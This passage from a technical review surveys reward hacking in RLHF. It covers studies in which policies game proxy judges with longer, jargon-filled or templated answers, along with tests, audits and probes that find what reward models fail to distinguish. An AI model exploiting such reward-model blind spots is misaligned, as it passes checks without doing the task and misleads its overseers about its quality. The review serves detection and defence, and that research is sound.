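More recent experiments use stronger judges and realistic tasks. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer medical and science questions. The reward was the score GPT-4o-mini gave each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to questions from a different benchmark in the same field.

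On the medical questions, both judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter model rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the training judge's score had reached 72%, and the gap between the two scores had widened from 29 to 44 points. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%.

The researchers then tried removing a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. These are the stronger judge's scores, with late averages taken over steps 400 to 600:

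| Task and model size | Peak, all criteria | Late average, all criteria | Late average, about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Medical, 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 26.2% |
| Medical, 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Science, 8B | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Science, 4B | 63.2% | 41.6% | 43.7% |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3% | 34.4% | 37.8% |

Dropping criteria usually slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the larger science model still lost 16.4 points from its peak. This is expected because the method uses the same criteria and the same judge, so it makes shortcuts harder to exploit without adding any information about what a good answer is.

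The stronger judge is also a language model and makes mistakes. A constant bias could not make its scores fall while the training judge's scores rose. A bias that changed along with the policy could, but the researchers also found that the policy's responses became repetitive and template-like late in training, which supports their explanation that the policy was learning shortcuts.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy reward whose correlation with correctness stayed near zero throughout training and frequently dipped below it. On 320 held-out examples, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers changing from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and more legal jargon.

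The decline began early. On a smaller set of 84 examples, accuracy was 50% after 15 of the 476 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45. The recorded KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a policy can apparently lose a lot of accuracy without moving far by this measure.

If the correlation were zero on every prompt, accuracy at the ideal optimum should hardly change at first. Accuracy may have fallen because the correlation was negative within individual prompts and disappeared when the researchers pooled them. Or the network may have generalised a lawyerly style in ways that the formula, which treats each prompt separately, does not capture.

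### When an imperfect proxy does no harm

Optimising an incomplete proxy can still maximise the true utility. Neth gives an example with two qualities, $x$ and $y$, where $x + y \leq 5$ and the true utility is $x + 2y$. Maximising a proxy that counts only $y$ means spending the whole budget on $y$, which also maximises the true utility because a unit of $y$ is always worth twice as much as a unit of $x$.

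Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that an incomplete proxy is safe if the optimiser keeps every missing attribute at its starting value, since every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. This is hard to do for attributes that nobody has identified. Without that restriction, optimising a proxy built from the attributes people currently value most, relative to the resources they require, still improves outcomes for a while, provided that the optimiser doesn't waste resources. In the logarithmic example, increasing $a$ helps until $a = 5$. Beyond that point, the developer would need to learn that $b$ had become the scarcer quality and change the proxy.

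The harm also depends on which responses the proxy misjudges, as in Wahi's toy example. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses proxies that distort the true reward by different amounts at different reward levels, and finds that errors among the best-scoring responses do by far the most damage. A proxy with such errors can look acceptable while the policy stays near its starting point, then fail badly as the policy moves further away. Errors among poor responses matter much less, because training soon makes those responses rare.

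The true reward can also improve throughout optimisation, or decline and then recover, according to work by Khalaf and colleagues that Wahi cites. In Wahi's own experiment, a change to a prompt raised a proxy score for how well a model's explanations matched the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score rose because the model imitated the vocabulary of the expected explanations. Its precision at identifying defects did not improve, but showed no sign of falling either.

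Developers who know roughly how well a proxy tracks the true reward can train against the worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has a given correlation $\rho$ with the proxy under the reference policy. They train the policy to maximise its lowest score across these rewards.

Rescale both rewards to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy. Let $m$ be the trained policy's average proxy reward, and let $\chi^2$ measure how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. If the trained policy does nothing that the reference policy never does, the improvement in true reward is at least

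$$\rho\, m - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}.$$

The quantity $\chi^2 - m^2$, which is never negative, represents movement that does not directly follow the proxy. This movement can reduce the qualities the proxy ignores. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $m = 1$, a policy with $\chi^2 = 1.25$ is guaranteed to improve the true reward by at least about 0.07. If $\chi^2$ is 2, the lower bound is −0.37, so the true reward may have fallen.

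When $\rho$ is zero, the bound is never positive, and the only way to guarantee no loss is to avoid any movement that the proxy does not account for. Robust training can therefore protect an inherited quality uncorrelated with the proxy, but it cannot guarantee an improvement in that quality.

Liu, Sun and Zheng tested the method on simulated traffic, pandemic policy, glucose control and tomato watering. They also tested it on RLHF, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. The method did better in the worst case than an earlier one that only penalises movement away from the reference policy. Its guarantee depends on knowing $\rho$, which nobody can measure directly when the true reward is hidden, so the researchers tried several values and used 0.4 for RLHF.

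They also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the pandemic simulation, for example, the proxy left out political costs, which had a large weight in the true reward. When the evaluation included features absent from training, the general method's performance fell only slightly, but the feature-based version did worse.

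## Testing preference data and reward scores for missing distinctions

Developers can protect a quality from optimisation only if they know the reward model ignores it. They can often find this out before training a policy, with tests that use only the preference data or the reward scores. The main obstacle is that most of these tests check a distinction somebody has already thought of.

### The matched-pair test

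Suppose a developer suspects that a reward model ignores whether a proof is valid. The most direct test has four steps:

1. Collect prompts like those the policy will face.
2. For each prompt, take a valid proof and make a copy with one invented step, keeping the length, layout and tone the same.
3. Score both versions and record the gap, $d = r(x, y_{\text{valid}}) - r(x, y_{\text{fabricated}})$.
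4. Count how often the valid version scores higher, and average the gaps.

If the reward model ignores validity, the valid version of a proof will score higher than the invalid one about half the time, and the average gap will be near zero. How much a small gap affects the policy depends on the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$, because the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing the valid version over the invalid one by $\exp(d/\beta)$, where $d$ is the gap. A gap of 0.1 raises those odds by about 10% when $\beta = 1$, but more than sevenfold when $\beta = 0.05$.

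A success rate of 50% can also mean that the reward model's preferences cancel out across prompts. To check, the developer can score paraphrases of the same proof. If inventing a step changes the score no more than rewording a sentence does, the distinction is probably missing. If inventing a step changes the score much more, but raises it on some prompts and lowers it on others, the reward model is responding to the invented steps inconsistently.

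Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that a reward model's preferences can vary with the prompt. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, an open-weight reward model that led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. It did not favour lists across 512 varied prompts, but strongly favoured them across 64 requests for how-to guides.

Writing hundreds of pairs by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a language model do the editing. The editor may change more than it should, for instance by correcting a typo while removing a compliment. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used editors from three companies so their results would depend less on one editor's tendencies. *RATE* (2024) edits each response twice, with the second edit reversing the first. Comparing the two edited versions cancels out much of the effect of changes the editor makes to every text.

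### How many pairs a test needs

If a reward model scores the valid proof higher 60% of the time, a test on 194 pairs has an 80% chance of distinguishing this from coin-flipping at the usual 5% significance level. Halving the rate's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

A non-significant result does not prove that a distinction is missing. Suppose the reward model scores the valid proof higher in 104 of 194 pairs, or 53.6%. This is not significantly different from chance, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 61%. The scores might be unrelated to validity, or they might favor valid proofs often enough that the preference is worth keeping.

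To show that a distinction is missing, the developer needs an equivalence test. This starts with a margin, say 45% to 55%, within which the success rate would be too close to chance to matter. The developer concludes that the distinction is missing, for practical purposes, only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. (The 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.) The approximate number of pairs for an 80% chance of success is slightly higher than for an ordinary test:

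| Distance from 50% | Pairs to detect a preference of this size | Pairs to rule one out, if the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 194 | 215 |
| 5 points | 783 | 860 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 5,350 |

Testing many features creates a different problem, false positives. If a developer tests 200 features at the 5% level and none of them affects the score, about ten will still appear to affect it. These errors are false alarms in a search for biases, but they are more dangerous when the features are things people care about, because about ten missing distinctions will seem to be present.

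The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which here reduces it to 0.025%. Detecting a 60% success rate then takes about 500 pairs per feature instead of 194, which is practical when a language model writes the pairs.

### Which features a reward model has learned

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) estimated the effects of many features at once from an existing dataset. They compared two versions of a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, one trained on HH-RLHF and other data, and one trained only on the other data.

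GPT-4 Turbo labelled the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence. Revel and colleagues then fitted a regression to the scores:

$$r(x_i, y) = a_i + \sum_k b_k f_k(y) + \text{error}.$$

$f_k(y)$ is 1 if the response has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $a_i$ accounts for what the two responses to prompt $i$ have in common. The coefficient $b_k$, which they call the feature imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds when the other features stay the same.

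Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, so the model went from penalising harmless responses to rewarding them. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

An imprint near zero would suggest a missing distinction, but it can also result from poor labels. If GPT-4 Turbo often mislabels a feature, the estimated imprint will tend to shrink towards zero even if the reward model responds strongly to that feature. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may change if a different language model supplies them.

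They also measured alignment resistance, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the human-rejected response higher. After training, this was 26%. The model was wrong both before and after training on 18% of all pairs, and went from right to wrong on another 8%. Training still raised its agreement with the human labels from 57% to 74%.

A reward model could have an alignment resistance of 26% because it ranks 52% of the pairs at random and the rest correctly, or because it has learned the opposite of what people wanted on 26% of them. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much the model is missing.

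Some of the human labels are also doubtful. In 73% of pairs, GPT-4 Turbo found neither response more helpful or harmless than the other. Where it did find a difference, it agreed with the human on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked wrongly both times. The human labels may have been careless, or both models may have missed something the humans noticed. Finding out which requires reading the pairs, not just comparing scores and labels.

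### Whether a distinction survives typos and translation

A reward model may capture a distinction in clean text and lose it when the text is messier. When Revel and colleagues had a language model reword about 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell by three percentage points. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a formal test for this kind of weakness.

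They take pairs in which one response is known to be better and calculate the reward model's confidence in it, meaning the Bradley–Terry probability that people would prefer it. Then they alter the text in ways that should not affect which response is better, and calculate the confidence again. There are ten kinds of alteration:

- Five change the prompt, by adding quotation marks for emphasis, stray spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link or typing errors.
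- Five change the responses, by substituting synonyms, adding length, adding Markdown formatting, translating them, or combining translation with extra length and formatting.

Let $\Delta_i$ be the drop in confidence on pair $i$. If an alteration has no systematic effect, a drop of 0.1 is as likely as a rise of 0.1, so randomly flipping the signs of the $\Delta_i$ should make no difference. The test flips them $B$ times and counts the number of times, $c$, that the flipped data produce a test statistic at least as large as the real one. The p-value is then

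$$p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}.$$

For example, if 4 of 999 random flips match or exceed the real result, $p$ is 0.005. The audit also calculates an effect size, the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. A reward model fails if the drop is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a margin that the auditor sets. Because the audit runs ten tests on each model, it applies a further correction to limit the expected share of false alarms among the failures.

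Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models on the chat questions in RM-Bench, a public benchmark. At least one alteration significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models. For seven of these, only changes to the responses had this effect, while for the other 15 both kinds of change did. (The paper's text gives 21 models for both kinds, but its results table shows 15.) Translation significantly lowered the confidence of all 22 models, and synonyms lowered that of 20. Some of this may be reasonable, since a translation can lose part of what made the better response better. The models were much more stable on maths and code than on chat and safety.

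The audit's results also predicted problems in training. Zang and colleagues chose five reward models that had done well in the audit and five that had done badly. With each, they trained one policy on clean text and another on altered text, and GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the less often its altered-text policy won, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The correlation across all 26 models would probably be weaker, because these ten came from the two extremes.

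A reward model that does not register a distinction at all can pass this audit. If it always gives valid and fabricated proofs equal scores, its confidence is 50% before and after any alteration, so the audit has no drop to detect. A developer should therefore first run a matched-pair test to check that the reward model captures the distinction.

### Signs of hidden context in the comparisons

Hidden context, such as who is judging, can leave evidence in the comparisons themselves. Siththaranjan and colleagues detect this with distributional preference learning, which fits a range of possible scores to each response instead of a single score. In one version, each response has a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

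$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_1) - \mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2 + s(y_2)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s$ suggests that hidden context affects how good the response seems.

Each comparison records only which response won, but the pattern of wins can show how much annotators disagree about a response. A response that annotators agree is mediocre nearly always beats terrible responses and loses to excellent ones, while one that half of them love and half hate wins about half the time against both.

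This works only if each response is compared with several others. In the college-admissions chatbot example, which has two possible answers, the data provide only one win rate, 80%, and many combinations of means and spreads fit it equally well.

For a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]},$$

the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. The rest comes from hidden context. On HH-RLHF, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for the two combined, where the question each rater had answered was hidden. A second version of the method, which allows distributions of any shape over a fixed set of scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

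The combined data had the lowest $r^2$ in both versions. But an $r^2$ of 0.53 came from the combined data in one version and from the harmlessness data alone in the other, so an $r^2$ means little without one from a comparable dataset.

The method also found large spreads where it should have. Siththaranjan and colleagues then scored each response by the first percentile of its range of scores, which penalises responses whose quality is disputed. With the second version of the method, this reduced the share of jailbreak prompts on which the model scored the harmful answer higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed the same.

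Distributional preference learning can flag responses affected by a missing distinction before anyone has named it, but it doesn't identify the distinction. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the responses whose scores have the largest spreads, though careless labelling can also produce a large spread. The method depends on disagreement between annotators, so it can't detect a problem if every annotator approves of fluent but fabricated proofs.

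### What benchmarks leave out

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on public benchmarks. RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, PPE and RMB cover general abilities. Zang and colleagues list others that cover particular abilities, such as judging role-play or responses in many languages. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench to test whether a reward model has become less susceptible to superficial features.

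A reward model can miss a distinction with almost no effect on its average accuracy. If validity determines which response is better in 1% of a benchmark's pairs, a reward model that performs at chance on those pairs loses only half a percentage point. Separate scores for each category reveal this only if the benchmark's designers made validity a category.

Highly ranked reward models can still have known faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art. They found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards answers in a particular order.

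### Finding distinctions that nobody has listed

A tester has to think of a distinction before making matched pairs for it, and people also came up with the 19 features in SEAL and the ten alterations in Reward Auditor. Several recent methods generate candidate distinctions automatically, from either the preference data or the reward scores.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start with the preference data. They embed each response and subtract one embedding from the other within each pair. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks each difference down into a few recurring features. They use 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes that feature in words, for example as the use of emojis.

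The features show what the dataset can measure before anyone labels it. If the two responses in every pair are either both secular or both traditional in outlook, no number of labels will show which outlook people prefer. Movva and colleagues found a similar contrast between PRISM and Community Alignment. Annotators for both datasets received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with diverse values, and these differed more in content.

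The list of features makes a missing distinction easier to notice, but a developer still has to think of the distinction to see that it is absent.

Movva and colleagues then tested which features predict people's choices. Their method identified refusals as one such feature without anyone suggesting it. On LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, and many of the rejected refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. When the team addressed this fault in the data by reversing the labels on 1,000 of these pairs, the accuracy of a reward model trained on the data rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on safety questions, where guessing would score 25%.

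On average, the features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices, so they miss a good deal of what a reward model can learn. Movva and colleagues also filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. The method would therefore be a poor way to discover that a reward model ignores whether proofs are valid.

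*Inverse Constitutional AI* uses the same kind of data to extract written principles that help a language model reproduce people's choices. Movva and colleagues report that their method finds more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

Other methods start with a reward model's scores. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy give a language model a set of responses with their scores and ask it which features are more common in the high-scoring responses. For each candidate feature, an editing model makes matched pairs of responses that differ in that feature. The reward model scores the pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges them. The most promising candidates go through further rounds of variation and testing.

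The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 finalist features for Skywork-V2-8B. On new prompts, the researchers confirmed that the reward model favoured ten of these features and the judge disliked them. One feature the search found was triple spaces between words, which few testers would have thought of. The search started with a proposal about typing errors, prompted by a typo in a sampled response, and reached triple spaces three rounds later.

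Another finalist was unsourced quotations from officials in answers about made-up events. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy then ran a broader test and found that adding invented details to such answers raised the score by 2.52 points on average. A lead of that size corresponds to a prediction that 93% of people would prefer the invented details, but the judge preferred them only 16% of the time.

He and colleagues train a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. They test each explanation by adding the feature it names to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Both edits moved the score in the predicted direction for 38% to 48% of explanations, depending on the models involved. The rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training, and 19% to 23% for an earlier method with a preset list of attributes. Most explanations fail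 this test even with the best version, so they are useful as candidates for a matched-pair test but not as findings.

*BiasScope* (2026) automates a similar search for language models used as judges. It tests a judge on examples altered to trigger known biases and collects the judge's explanations of its own mistakes. A second model searches these explanations for new biases, and the method keeps those that pass a further test.

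An exhaustive search doesn't require any candidates. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in a model's vocabulary as a complete reply to a prompt. Reward models built on different base models showed systematic differences in values. But a one-token reply can't contain an argument, so this search can't show whether a reward model distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones.

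Methods that explain high scores are better at finding misweighted distinctions than missing ones. The search could detect triple spaces because they raised the score, but a feature that the reward model ignores has no effect on the scores.

A developer could look for missing distinctions by collecting pairs of responses that the reward model scores almost equally but where a stronger judge clearly prefers one, then asking a language model what the preferred responses have in common. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy already measure the reward model's and the judge's preferences separately, so their method would need little modification. The search could find only distinctions that the judge recognises. For example, if neither the reward model nor the judge can check proofs, the search would miss differences in validity.

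The sampled responses also limit what an audit can find. When Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted known biases in a reward model, the language model was most likely to propose the right feature when only some of the responses had it. Later rounds of variation can reach features that were absent from the samples, but only through a series of lucky proposals. If the policy discovers a trick late in training, the responses available to the auditor before then may not contain it.

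## Looking inside the reward model

A matched-pair test can show that a reward model ignores whether a proof is valid, but not whether the distinction is missing from the embedding or only from the final layer's output.

The same uncertainty arises with weak distinctions. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found that reward models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness often do worse than models trained for only one. Accuracy alone cannot show whether such a model fails to represent something or represents it but gives it too little weight, so the paper also compares the models' internal representations.

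### Absent or ignored

The final layer of a typical reward model computes $r = w^\top \phi(x,y) + b$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the embedding of prompt $x$ and response $y$, $w$ is a list of weights, and $b$ is a constant. Let $\delta$ be the embedding of a valid proof minus the embedding of a fabricated one. The gap between their scores is $w^\top\delta$, which is zero if $\delta = 0$ or if $\delta$ is orthogonal to $w$.

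Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and the reward model's weights are $w = (1, 2)$. A valid proof at $(5, 1)$ and a fabricated one at $(3, 2)$ both score 7, because their difference, $\delta = (2, -1)$, is orthogonal to $w$. Adding a tenth of $\delta$ to the weights gives $(1.2, 1.9)$, so the valid proof scores 7.9 and the fabricated one 7.4. If both proofs had been at $(5, 1)$, no choice of weights could have given them different scores.

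When the embedding has 4,096 numbers, the final layer's output changes along only one direction and stays the same along the other 4,095, so the reward model can encode many distinctions that don't affect the reward.

If the embedding instead contains no information about validity, no final layer can reward it. This follows from the data processing inequality, which implies that a reward model's output can carry no more information about an attribute than its embedding does. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use this inequality in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* to remove biases, since taking information about length out of the embedding also keeps it out of the score.

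A developer may therefore be able to repair an encoded but unused distinction by refitting the final layer. This still takes some new labels, because comparisons from people who could not check proofs would produce much the same weights as before. Refitting can also have side effects, because adding $\epsilon\delta$ to the weights changes the score gap of every other pair by $\epsilon\,\delta^\top\eta$, where $\eta$ is that pair's difference in embedding. For example, if the fabricated proofs were longer, the new weights might penalise length everywhere.

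If the embedding lacks a distinction, recovering it requires a new representation and data that teaches the distinction. A new representation can also help when the old one contains spurious information. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) learned a representation with separate bias-free and spurious parts. A reward model trained on the bias-free part alone had much higher worst-case accuracy than one trained on both. The second model could have ignored the spurious part, but training did not teach it to.

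### What a linear probe can find

A developer can find out which fault a reward model has by training a linear probe to separate the embeddings of valid proofs from those of fabricated ones. The probe has the same form as the final layer, so its accuracy on new proofs indicates how well a refitted final layer could separate them.

The new proofs are essential because two hundred matched pairs provide only 400 points, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can almost always separate 400 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses linear probes because they are simple enough to read what a state encodes without learning the task themselves, and it never tests a probe on a question used to train it. For proofs, avoiding that overlap means keeping both versions of each proof on the same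 side of the train-test split.

As with policies, a successful probe does not show that a reward model uses the information the probe finds, but here the developer is looking for unused information. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), a study of agents trained by reinforcement learning, takes a successful probe to show only that information is "linearly recoverable". To test whether an agent uses the information, the study edits the activations along the probe's direction and compares the effect on the agent's action with that of a random edit of the same size. For the final layer of a reward model, the developer can calculate the effect directly, because moving the embedding by $v$ changes the score by $w^\top v$.

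A failed probe is harder to interpret. The embedding may lack the distinction, or may encode it in a way that no linear classifier can detect, such as by whether two of the embedding's coordinates have the same sign. Refitting a linear final layer would not help in either case, but a nonlinear one might help in the second.

Fein and colleagues found both clear and doubtful cases of separability in five reward models. They measured it by the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. In an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, the AUC for verbose against concise answers was 0.996. After they removed one direction from the embedding, it fell to 0.509, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

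They also compared agreement with a user who is right and agreement with a user who is wrong. The embeddings did not separate the two cleanly, with an AUC between 0.491 and 0.771 across the five models. Removing a general "agreement" direction did not help much. On multiple-choice maths questions that the Allen Institute's model got wrong by itself, a correct suggestion from the user led it to the right answer 96.3% of the time before the removal and 27.6% after. On questions it got right by itself, it switched to a user's wrong answer 75.6% of the time before and 88.7% after.

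### Features that nobody has labelled

A probe needs labelled examples of a distinction, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds recurring features without them. It approximates the embedding as a sum $\phi \approx \sum_i f_i d_i + c$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, and $c$ is a constant. Substituting this into the formula for the score gives

$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i) + \text{constant},$$

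so $w^\top d_i$ is the effect of one unit of feature $i$ on the score.

An early study, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, used this approach to find the features that most raised or lowered the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, ranked features by how much their activity differed between preferred and rejected responses in safety data. They could then strengthen or weaken a reward model's safety judgements by using the rankings to alter a small part of the data, without harming the model's performance on general chat. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model so researchers can trace each score to particular features.

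This work mostly concerns features that affect the score. A developer looking for missing distinctions could instead list features that are often active but have $w^\top d_i$ close to zero.

The list would be very long, however, because a feature can have little effect on the score just by chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 1/64. Most of the features on the list would rightly have little effect on the score, and a person would have to pick out the few that should affect it. An autoencoder also reconstructs the embedding imperfectly and may have no feature for a rare distinction.

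When a developer already knows which distinction to look for, a probe is a simpler choice than a sparse autoencoder. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which sparse autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at probing tasks.

### Tracing a score through the network

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, introduces a software library for examining how a reward model arrives at its score. Each layer of the network has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Each part adds a vector to a running total, and the final total at the last word is the embedding. Apart from a normalisation step, the score is therefore a sum of contributions:

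$$r = w^\top h_0 + \sum_{\ell}\left(w^\top a_\ell + w^\top m_\ell\right) + b,$$

where $h_0$ is the initial vector, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $\ell$ add. Calculating these contributions is called attribution. Patching is an experiment that replaces one part's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected response, then measures the change in score.

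Nadaf examined two open 32-layer reward models using about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench. In Skywork-Reward, the gap between the preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 objectives, this happened between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the type of pair.

The paper's main finding is that attribution did not predict the effects of patching. The average rank correlation between them was −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork-Reward example, the last feed-forward part contributed 5.60 points to the score, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward part changed the score by 30.31 points.

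Nadaf attributes this to other parts of the network compensating for the one replaced, but nothing comes after the last feed-forward part that could compensate for it. A better explanation may be that the library replaces activations only up to the end of the shorter response. If the rejected response is shorter, the activation at the preferred response's last word stays the same, and that is the only place where the last feed-forward part can affect the score. The correlations also come from just three pairs per model. Contribution and causal effect are still different quantities, but these results are weak evidence of how much they usually differ.

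The library can also measure how closely a concept's direction aligns with $w$. In Skywork-Reward, the cosines for six concepts ranged from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement. Confidence had a cosine of 0.261, so hedging and confidence both appeared to raise the score, although they are nearly opposite. The extracted directions may share a component unrelated to either concept.

Nadaf has proposed but not yet run several of the most relevant experiments. One is to break down the scores using sparse autoencoder features. Another is to leave one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, use the library to predict which quality a policy will neglect, then train a policy and check the prediction. A third is to edit the final layer so that it stops rewarding an unwanted concept. Nadaf leaves open whether a policy trained on the edited reward model would also stop producing that concept.

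### From the reward model to the policy

Two later papers edit only the final layer of the reward model. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) starts with pairs of responses that match in length and structure, but only one contains a flaw, such as a false authority or a missing caveat. It takes the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly and averages their embedding differences for each type of flaw. It then subtracts from $w$ $\alpha$ times the part of $w$ that lies along these average directions.

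On new pairs with the targeted flaws, accuracy rose by 15 to 36 percentage points across the eight reward models, and in every case it rose more than with fine-tuning. The embeddings must already have contained much of the distinction, since the edit changed only the final layer. With $\alpha = 1$ the final layer would have ignored the flaw directions, but the chosen values were between 1.10 and 2.50, so the edited models penalised them. However, GPT-5-mini wrote many of the flawed responses, so the directions may partly reflect its style of editing.

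Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, went on to train policies. Their method learns a separate edit for each of several attributes, such as length and sycophancy, and chooses which edits to apply to a new dataset without knowing which responses people prefer. They trained two policies on a reward model before and after editing, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results:

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Sycophancy | Average words |
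|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.03 | 291 |

The edits carried over to the policies, which partly answers Nadaf's question. But they corrected the weights of distinctions the reward model already used. Neither paper gives weight to a distinction that the final layer ignored and then trains a policy with the edited reward model.

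Developers can also use the embeddings directly during policy training. Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, show that a reward model can give similar scores to responses that its embeddings clearly separate. Their method samples a group of responses to each prompt and replaces the scores $r_i$ with the values $x_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (x_i - r_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2,$$

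where $K_{ij}$ is larger for responses with more similar embeddings. This keeps the new scores near the old ones but pulls similar responses towards each other.

With one common training algorithm, the method raised a Qwen policy's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 51.5% to 57.8%. Measuring similarity between scores rather than between embeddings gave almost no benefit, and randomly reassigning the embeddings produced a worse policy than ordinary training. The embeddings therefore contained useful information that the individual scores lacked.

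This method can reduce noise that obscures a weak preference, but it cannot restore a distinction that is completely missing from the scores. If all the original scores are equal, leaving them unchanged makes both sums zero, so the new scores are equal too.

### Deliberate compression

Some researchers deliberately reduce the information in a reward model's representation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that reward models fail partly because they fit irrelevant features of their training data. Its method, InfoRM, uses an information bottleneck, which trains a compressed representation $z$ to keep the information about the responses that predicts people's choices and discard the rest.

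They found that responses which exploit the reward model tend to be outliers in this compressed space. The test measures a response's distance from the reference policy's responses,

$$D^2 = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of $z$ for those responses. If $z$ follows a normal distribution, a cut-off of $p < 0.01$ flags about 1% of ordinary responses, so a much higher share during training is a warning of reward hacking. Miao and colleagues report the pattern across four language models and 15 datasets. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, policies trained with InfoRM consistently did better than those trained with a standard reward model.

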